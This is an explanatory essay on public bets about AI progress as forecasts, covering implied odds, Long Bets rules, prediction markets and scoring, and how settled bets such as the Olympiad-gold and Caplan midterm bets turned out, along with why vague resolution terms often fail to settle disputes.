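# Public bets on AI as forecasts: track record and limits

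## How a public bet works and how it differs from a forecasting platform

A public bet is a bet between named people who publish its terms, stakes and outcome. In 1870, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace staked £500 that he could prove a flat-Earth theorist wrong. A bet on artificial intelligence (AI) dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Others have since bet on whether AI will speed up economic growth and on whether the AI market will crash.

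The argument for public bets is that pundits usually lose nothing when they are wrong. Wired also observed in 2002 that people remember the few predictions that come true. A bettor who is wrong loses the stake, and a published record makes the error harder to forget. A bet can also serve as a forecast because its odds imply a probability, though it is less clear how much that probability reveals about what the bettors believe.

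### From odds to a probability

Suppose Ann stakes $1 against Ben's $3 that some event will happen. She gains $3 if it happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, her expected gain is 3p − (1 − p), which is zero when p = 25%. This break-even probability is the bet's implied probability. For a stake S and possible gain W, it equals S / (S + W).

A recent AI bet works the same way with larger stakes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that five people agreed on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The implied probability that he wins is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%. Two more pairs bet on the same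 terms, bringing the total stakes to $300,000.

If both men care only about expected winnings, MacAskill must put the chance of such growth above 20% and Moll must put it below. The bet doesn't show how far above or below, since two people at 21% and 19% could sign it, and so could two people at 80% and 1%. So the probability implied by an accepted bet is a lower bound on one person's estimate and an upper bound on the other's.

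Even the bound is approximate, because people don't care only about expected winnings. Their wealth also matters. When the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties, the stakes were $400, according to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*. That was probably too little to make either man weigh his belief more carefully. A cautious person, meanwhile, may turn down a large bet at odds that look favourable, so a refusal proves little about what that person believes.

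A dollar may also be worth more to a bettor in one outcome than in the other. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt expects a crash by 2029 and treats the bet as a hedge. If the crash comes, he wants the money to organise communities against the weakened AI companies. Marcus, an experienced trader, took the other side to make a profit. If Ann similarly had more use for the money if she won, and each dollar were worth twice as much to her then, she would take her $1-to-win-$3 bet at any probability above about 14%, though the odds still imply 25%. The growth bet may have the opposite effect. MacAskill's side collects when the country is much richer and a given sum probably matters less, so a belief of just over 20% might not have been enough for them to take the bet.

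A bettor who wants attention, or wants to be seen standing up for a view, may accept odds that someone betting only for money would refuse. In January 2008, the investor Warren Buffett made a $1 million bet that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds. Kelly, in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008), explains that the bet stayed private until June so that the bettors could coordinate the press coverage. Larger stakes reduce this problem somewhat. A commenter on the AI crash bet complained that small stakes allow "cheap signaling".

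### Long Bets

Buffett, Rees and Kapor all placed their bets through Long Bets, a site launched in 2002 by the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit set up to encourage long-term thinking. The writers Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded the site, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon helped pay for it.

A bet on Long Bets starts as a prediction. The predictor registers under a real name, argues in writing that the subject matters and that the prediction will come true, and pays $50 to publish it. The subject must have social or scientific importance, and the prediction must run for at least two years, with no upper limit. Anyone may then challenge it with a counter-argument. The challenge becomes a bet once the predictor accepts it, the two sides agree on a stake of at least $200 each, and the foundation approves.

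The odds are always even and there are no partial wins. Both bettors pay at the start, but the predictor puts in $50 less because they have already paid the fee. The money counts as a donation to the foundation, which keeps the site legal under American gambling law. The foundation invests the money and keeps half the growth. The stakes and the other half of the growth go to a charity the winner chooses. If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, their agreement decides the bet; otherwise the foundation decides. Nearly two decades after the launch, Business Insider reported the same $50 fee and $200 minimum.

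The page for Keith and Haughey (2011) shows readers both bettors' names and arguments, the $1,000 stakes, the two charities and the test that would settle the bet. Jeremy Keith predicted that the web address of the prediction itself would stop working within eleven years, and Matthew Haughey bet that it wouldn't. For Haughey to win, the address had to lead, directly or through a redirect, to a page containing the text of the prediction between 00:01 and 23:59 UTC on 22 February 2022. The address still worked, so Haughey won.

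Long Bets has attracted few bets. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the writer and researcher Gwern Branwen counted 29 registered bets in February 2017, fifteen years after the site's launch, of which 9 had finished. Most dated from the first few years. Buffett's bet accounted for $1 million of the roughly $1.04 million then outstanding.

Predictions were more plentiful, with about 207 still on the site. By Branwen's count, expired predictions had turned out false more than three times as often as true. That was a generous count that left out the hardest cases, and it is one person's tally of predictions on many subjects, only a small part of them about AI. Still, anyone who offers to bet at even odds should think the claim more likely than not, so well-calibrated predictors would have been right at least half the time.

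In principle, a sceptic could have profited from this overconfidence. Branwen tried to, with $1,200 set aside for charity, by offering bets against claims such as the teleportation of books by 2020. Few if any of the predictors accepted. A predictor had to pay the $50 but did not have to put up the $200 in advance, and could ignore a challenger. The poor record therefore comes from people who said they were willing to bet, though most of them never did.

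The even-odds rule also excludes many real disagreements. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance can bet against someone who gives it 60%. Two people who give it 2% and 40% disagree much more, but at even odds both would want to bet against the event.

### The cost of a locked-up stake

Money in a long bet could have been earning a return elsewhere, and the return that a bettor gives up is the lock-up cost. Branwen worked out how sure a bettor must be to cover it. Take someone who means to give b dollars to charity. Left in a stock index fund at 7% a year, the money grows to b × 1.07^t after t years. If the same person bets it, two stakes of b grow at 3% a year, and the charity receives the lot with probability p and nothing otherwise. The b cancels out, and the bet is the better choice when

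2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

The 7% and the 3% are Branwen's assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (Kaufman, 2019) makes a similar calculation, assuming that money earns 7% both inside and outside the bet and that the foundation keeps half the growth inside it. Under these assumptions, a bettor breaks even at the following probabilities of winning.

| Length of bet | Branwen's assumptions | Kaufman's assumptions |
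|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 53% |
| 5 years | 60% | 58% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 18 years | 99% | 77% |
| 30 years | cannot pay | 88% |

On Branwen's figures, the limit is a little over 18 years. Beyond that, even a bettor who is certain to win and double the stake would do better in the index fund. Kaufman's figures give no such limit, but the confidence required rises steadily with the length of the bet. Branwen thought a 3% return on the stakes was optimistic. If the stakes earned nothing, a ten-year bet would already require 98% confidence.

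The bar applies to both bettors, so on Branwen's assumptions a ten-year bet makes financial sense only if one puts the probability of the event above 73% and the other puts it below 27%. The Kapor–Kurzweil bet runs for 27 years, which is longer than Branwen's limit. On Kaufman's assumptions, each man would have needed to be about 86% sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense.

Presumably neither of them did this calculation. A programmer who wrote the original software for the site, commenting on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, accepted the arithmetic but said that nobody makes a Long Bet to raise more money for charity. In the programmer's account, Buffett wanted to make a point in public, and a million dollars was a trivial sum to him. That seems right, but if bettors will pay to make a point, the odds they accept are weaker evidence of what they believe, which makes the bets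 less useful as forecasts. Buffett did mind the cost of locking up the money. He and his opponent kept their stakes out of the foundation's fund, bought Treasury bonds and later exchanged them for shares in Buffett's company.

People who trust each other can avoid the cost by handing over no money until the bet is settled. The growth bet, for example, has no escrow. Under its terms it is an honour commitment "backed by reputation", and the parties will adjust the sums for inflation. In *Long Term Bets* (2019), Kaufman describes settling most bets by email with friends, and reserving joint investment accounts or Long Bets for larger sums or less trusted opponents.

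Informal bets can be forgotten or go unpaid. Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* describes a bet, for a bottle of wine, on whether a nuclear exchange would occur within about ten years. The winner had forgotten the bet when the loser wrote to offer the wine. He thanked the loser and remarked on how many people renege, then noticed a clause that cancelled the debt if neither of them remembered it in time.

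### Scored forecasts and traded prices

A forecasting platform collects many people's probabilities on one question and combines them, either by scoring the forecasters or by letting them trade.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform founded in 2015, scores its users' forecasts. Users enter a probability, or a range for a number or a date, without staking anything, and the site publishes a combined community forecast. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*, for a contest held in 2025, made entry free, let people update their forecasts as often as they liked and awarded prizes by Peer Score, which measures each forecaster against the others.

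A score can reward honesty without any money changing hands. The Brier score, one of the simplest, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% earns a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the true chance is q, and reports p, expects a penalty of

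q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest at p = q. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse, so the best policy is to report what one believes. A bettor has no such reason to reveal an exact figure, and in fact has a reason to hide it while haggling over the odds.

Scores over many questions make it possible to check a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance take place. Calibration is only part of skill, since someone who forecasts the average chance of rain every day will be calibrated but won't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Checking calibration also requires a large sample. By May 2017, Branwen had 2,263 judged predictions on PredictionBook, a site for recording personal forecasts, while all of Long Bets had 9 settled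 bets.

Counting wins and losses is a poor way to judge a bettor's forecasts. Someone who takes ten bets at the odds MacAskill got and wins only three still comes out five stakes ahead. A person who believed the chance of winning was 30% should have expected to lose any single bet.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 60 cents implies a probability of 60%. Traders buy if they think the chance is higher and sell if they think it is lower, and the price moves as news arrives. Manifold, which opened in December 2021, uses play money and lets any user create a market. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money.

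In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) rejects as false a common defense of real-money markets, that they work because traders have something to lose. He cites an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago. He has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he is not neutral, but he is also writing against the industry's biggest firms, after scandals over suspected insider trading on military operations and manipulated temperature readings.

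Betting real money also brings back the cost of tying that money up. In 2025 people put about $3.3 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported the profit on "No". A trader who can earn 5.5% elsewhere has no reason to push the price of "Yes" much below five cents, however absurd the event, so a price of a few cents on a distant question may only mean that traders had better uses for their money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* criticizes the big markets for drifting toward sports and away from questions such as whether AI will be misaligned, some of which are slow or hard to settle.

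The law further limits which bets can be offered. Knab reports in *Prediction markets get a rulebook* that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, has adopted a rule on when contracts tied to war, terrorism, gaming or unlawful activity are against the public interest.

| | Public bet | Metaculus | Manifold | Kalshi and Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Usually two named people | Any registered user | Any registered user | Traders, where the law allows |
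| Does the probability update? | No, the odds stay fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is locked up | The stake, unless the bet is on trust | Nothing | Play money, until sale or settlement | Real money, until sale or settlement |
| Who decides the outcome | The bettors, or an arbiter | The platform | Usually the creator of the market | The platform's settlement process |
| Is a named person answerable? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

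The Kapor–Kurzweil bet now exists in three of these forms. The original has stayed at even odds since 2002, regardless of developments in AI. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, turned it into a Metaculus question, and in 2025 the forecast there was 85% in favour of Kurzweil, with 525 people taking part. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* showed 60% in the same year. These forecasts are a much better guide to current opinion than odds fixed in 2002, though the 25-point gap between them is a reason not to treat either as exact. If the 85% forecast proves wrong, several hundred people, most of them unknown to the public, will lose some points, whereas Kapor and Kurzweil will have to answer for their bet by name.

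## What the settled AI bets show about timelines and pundits

Three AI bets with well-documented terms have ended since 2022, and the side that expected faster progress won all three. The sceptics underestimated AI on the tests they had agreed to. But someone who bets on fast progress can win at any time before the deadline, while a sceptic has to wait for it, so the first results were likely to favour those who expected fast progress.

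### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this far too high. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

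- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models
- a training run that used more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students
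- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- Tesla self-driving software that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 from Barnett and his co-bettor, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against another $500 of theirs, with a deadline of 1 January 2030, so Barnett's side needed only a 25% chance of winning that bet to break even. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet and was taking it for the odds.

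He soon had doubts about the other one too. Within months an AI model did far better on MATH than any before it. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were routine calculations. The test had looked hard because the previous record, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He conceded both bets in March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

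They would have lost the first bet anyway. OpenAI's o1 model passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and AI systems reached Olympiad gold in July 2025. It is less clear whether the other five milestones were met. The robot and Tesla milestones both required detailed public error rates, and probably failed because those were lacking. Since both men had already paid, nobody had to rule on the rest.

Barnett blamed himself for forecasting carelessly as well as for having long timelines. The computing power used in training had been doubling every six months, and a few more years of that growth would have met the second milestone. He had also set the Tesla milestone at a distance most drivers exceed in a lifetime. He still considered only one of the seven milestones, the dishwashing robot, a good prediction.

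He lost the bet but still didn't accept the view he had bet against. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, and he still expected regulation or war to cause delays. The bet couldn't have settled that disagreement. As one commenter pointed out, someone could accept the LessWrong post's 30% chance of dangerous AI and still turn down an even-odds bet on these milestones.

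### Five forecasts of Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had attended the Olympiad in 2008, made a separate bet on it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. They staked their credibility as forecasters, not money. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky appears to have won under the rules Christiano had posted on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

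The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also collected forecasts of nearly the same event from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their predictions. The table below compares the forecasts, and the last column gives the Brier penalty for each (lower is better).

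| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold | What the question required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | Gold by 2025, from forecasts of the year | 0.95 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | Gold for an AI built before the contest | 0.85 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | Gold by 2025, from forecasts of the year | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | At least 16% | The technical ability by the end of 2025 | 0.71 |
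| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% | Either bettor acknowledges success | 0.30 |

The wording mattered a little, since Christiano said he would have gone up to about 10% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of that year. The dates mattered much more. Manifold's 45% is hardly comparable with a forecast from 2022, because it came days before the contest and a year after a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard. Still, Manifold's traders had been bullish from early on. One described pushing the price down from 58% to 40% and thinking the trade was a bargain.

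One result is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky understands AI better than Christiano. An AI winning gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's, so the win is worth log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log2(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bit, enough to move an even split to about 52–48.

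We would therefore learn almost nothing from most bets like this. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit, so he would need about twenty similar bets to expect a gain of one bit. A bolder forecast would have been more informative. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits when AI won gold, but he would have lost 0.9 bit if it hadn't. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance, and he stayed at 16%.

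Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest was unusually lopsided. On coach Evan Chen's difficulty scale, the five problems that the systems solved rated 25 or lower, and the sixth rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. With one more hard problem, the same systems might have earned only silver, and Christiano might have won the bet.

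Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, and he doubted that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. The sixth problem was in combinatorics, and neither company's system solved it. He still thought his 8% had been too low. His first reaction in 2021 had been that gold was well over five years away, and he raised his estimate that same week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He said that wanting to stay consistent with his first reaction had kept his final number down. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked out the prediction he disagreed with most, which made it more likely to be one of Christiano's worst.

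### How forecasters did on other AI questions

The Olympiad was the tournament forecasters' biggest miss on AI, but language models also scored much higher than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Across all four AI questions, experts averaged 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

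The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, so the AI results don't mean that superforecasters are bad at forecasting in general. Both groups had expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and Barnett had the same complaint about his own predictions.

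A later group did better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
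| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents forecast only about a year ahead and had more recent data than the tournament's participants, so the comparison can't show that they were better forecasters. They predicted most benchmark results well, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. So accuracy on next year's benchmarks doesn't show whose timeline is right. The tournament's results also showed no clear link between short-run accuracy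 and beliefs about long-term risk.

Metaculus had a conspicuous miss in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a solution was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mowshowitz adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so active forecasters probably expected a solution somewhat sooner. One miss is too little evidence to judge the platform's accuracy on AI in general.

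### A concession before the event

By 2025 Besiroglu was betting on the other side. That March, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt was making fun of AI hype on social media, and Besiroglu proposed a bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms of the bet. By March 2030, AI models would have to be able to produce, on their own, number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The computing cost could be no more than $100,000 per paper. Litt would be the judge, and he said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the result was unclear.

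Litt's scepticism faded in stages. After the Olympiad gold, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model had solved ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and Litt conceded within days. Willison (2026) reports a claimed cost of under $2,000 per problem, though OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried at that price without success.

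Litt did so even though he judged that no AI had yet met the terms. He told Be Giant that he had made two mistakes. First, he had expected AI to do mathematics more the way people do, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In fact the models were producing excellent work in only a small part of the subject. Second, he had underestimated how fast the models would improve. A person who knew as much as they did in 2025 would already have been doing very good research, so he inferred that the models lacked some essential abilities. They picked up some of these more easily than he expected, and turned out not to need others because their strengths elsewhere made up for the gaps.

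Traders had been less sceptical than Litt. Besiroglu's Manifold market on the bet stood at 63% in October 2025, slipped to 56% in December and was back at 63% by April 2026. In the market's comments, Litt had agreed that an autonomous AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count as a win for Besiroglu. The proof that came in November wouldn't have qualified, because Alpöge had guided the work.

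### Why early results favour fast progress

Bets settled early can make AI sceptics look like worse forecasters than they are. Suppose people make 100 ten-year bets on AI milestones and the sceptics will eventually win half. If the other 50 milestones arrive at an even pace, 15 bets will have ended after three years, and the sceptics will have lost all of them. Their 50 wins will all come at the end of the decade.

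Early concessions make this worse. Litt conceded more than three years before his deadline. Someone betting on fast progress could also concede early, but has less reason to, since a year without a breakthrough doesn't make the news the way a breakthrough does.

One remedy is to count only bets whose deadlines have passed, such as Barnett and Besiroglu's 2026 bet and Christiano's with Yudkowsky. The sceptics lost both, but the losses aren't independent, because Olympiad gold decided one bet and was a milestone in the other. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a smaller bet on the same medal, in which Michael Vassar took the sceptical side.

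Bold predictions with short deadlines have a much worse record. Taylor (2025) checked a set of forecasts about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* and found that most had overestimated AI. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the year, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Taylor marked this false. Another forecaster had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of mathematical questions with a $1 million reward, but none did. The critic Gary Marcus, by contrast, correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four tasks on a list he had helped write.

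Taylor's collection is a convenience sample, and people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI. Nearly all the predictions in it were also statements or offers that nobody bet against. If sceptics had bet against more of them, the list of settled AI bets would look less one-sided.

### Whether bets discipline pundits

In 2012 the economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", meaning that it costs people money to say things they don't believe. His colleague Bryan Caplan promotes a Bettors' Oath, under which anyone challenged on a public statement must bet on it, refine it or retract it. In 2020, Econlib published Caplan's betting record of 21 wins and no losses, which he took as strong evidence of good judgment.

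If each of Caplan's bets had a 50% chance of success, he would have had about one chance in two million of winning 21 in a row. But a reader of Econlib noticed that Caplan usually bet on the status quo, and was surprised that anyone gave him even odds. If each bet had a 95% chance of success, he would win 21 in a row about a third of the time. So the record may show mainly that Caplan is good at finding people who will accept bad odds. It also doesn't show how he would do when the status quo changed.

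After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan (2023) argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. In January 2023 he bet Barnett, who by then expected faster progress, that no AI would earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Each man stood to lose $500, and Barnett paid his $500 at once. Caplan would grade the exams, and Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok if he thought an exam or a grade was unfair.

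Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he published the answers with his marks and wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". The Guardian reported the reversal in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90 on a new midterm, which Caplan also counted as an A in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. That result weakens the worry that the model had done well on the first exam because it had seen it in training.

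Caplan did not concede in 2023, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The terms allow him to wait, and Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed his chance at 7% in February 2025. His broader view is still being tested in another bet, which runs to the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

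These cases offer some support for Tabarrok. Barnett, Christiano, Litt and Caplan all explained in public where they had gone wrong, in more detail than pundits usually volunteer. Money is very unlikely to have been the reason, since the stakes were a few hundred dollars, or nothing in Christiano's case. Attaching their names to a definite claim probably did more. But people who agree to such bets may already be the kind who admit mistakes, and four cases can't show that betting made them more willing to do so.

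Fear of losing in public can also keep people from betting. A reader of Bet On It, Caplan's newsletter, said he would refuse the less likely side of a bet even at slightly favourable odds, because he would probably have to admit defeat in public. Barnett similarly feared that people would treat a loss as proof that he was deeply wrong, when he had never been very confident of winning. Even people with strong views held back from his offer. Only two took it, and he later said he was surprised that more hadn't.

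Prominent people can ignore a challenge to bet. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't, and others added money until the pool reached $500,000. Musk did not answer and kept making predictions. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, a prediction Taylor judged mostly false. In 2025 he said AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive the next year "for sure".

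## Why the terms of AI bets so often fail to settle the dispute

Musk's forecasts would have been hard to bet on even if he had answered Marcus, because two people can watch the same AI system and disagree about whether it is smarter than any human. A bet therefore needs resolution criteria, the written terms that decide who has won. These often fail because they contain words too vague to apply, such as "AGI", or because they rely on a proxy, a measurable event used in place of the thing in dispute, that turns out to miss what the bettors disagreed about. A bet can also depend on a test that may never be run.

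### Vague words

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual State of AI Report with "AGI 2027". He grades his own predictions each year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he did not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so it is unclear what he will be grading next autumn. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its panel of experts and superforecasters as AI that outdoes top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. The 23-year gap probably reflects some real disagreement, but part of it may come from different definitions of AGI.

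Marcus has tried harder than most to replace the word with a list of tasks. The list behind his offer to Musk, which Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described in Fortune, included writing software and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In December 2024 he agreed a bet on a longer list with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

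- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert
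- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into symbolic form

Marcus and Brundage describe the last four as tasks at the limit of human ability. Brundage needs at least two of them even if AI can do everything else. If AI can handle the proofs, he still needs a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, produced with little or no human involvement. The bet then depends on how "calibre" is judged, and people argue every year about which films deserved an Oscar. The science task isn't much easier to judge, because the discoveries must also be "paradigm-shifting", and it can take years to see whether a result has changed its field.

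A panel that both men accept will settle the bet. The panel has broad discretion, can consult anyone and can take months. It must judge whether a task was technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody had done it. This protects Brundage from losing just because no company expected to profit from a task such as writing obituaries with AI. But the panel may then have to decide whether an AI could have written a book when none has.

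The two men have already had to amend the terms. Obituaries must now match those in the New York Times for length and quality. The proof task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, until Litt, the mathematician who later conceded his own bet, raised concerns about it. It now covers only proofs that rest on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need at most N further pages of reading, with N to be announced. The AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20.

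Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so the implied probability that Brundage wins is 91%. Marcus would break even with a 9% chance of winning, so his accepting the bet is almost no evidence of what he believes. He and Brundage later added a note rightly asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The odds are also weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they look, because both men have pledged to give away their full amounts whoever wins, and the result decides only which charities get the money.

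In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%, based on 54 forecasters. Metaculus users were already 99% sure that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it before 2030, and 90% sure about the proofs, so they presumably saw the prize-calibre tasks as the obstacle. The 17% forecast is now too old to be much use. Neither man appears to have conceded, and the panel has another year before the deadline.

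A win for Marcus might not settle much, because an AI could do most office jobs and still fail enough of the tasks for Brundage to lose. He and Brundage agree that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they never agreed that completing only seven would be evidence against it. One commenter objected that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

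Bets with concrete terms can also end in dispute. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions within three years. He wrote five descriptions, one of them of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and needed correct pictures for three to win. That September he declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. The terms didn't say whether that was allowed, and Alexander, who stood to win, was the first to decide that it was. Readers objected, Vitor hadn't agreed to the change, and Alexander withdrew the claim. He declared victory again in 2025 with a newer model.

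### A test that nobody may run

The Kapor–Kurzweil bet has far more detailed terms, but somebody has to organise the test. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer can't pass for a person without having lived as one. People have bodies and feelings, and most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that this knowledge isn't in books, so a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about human experience.

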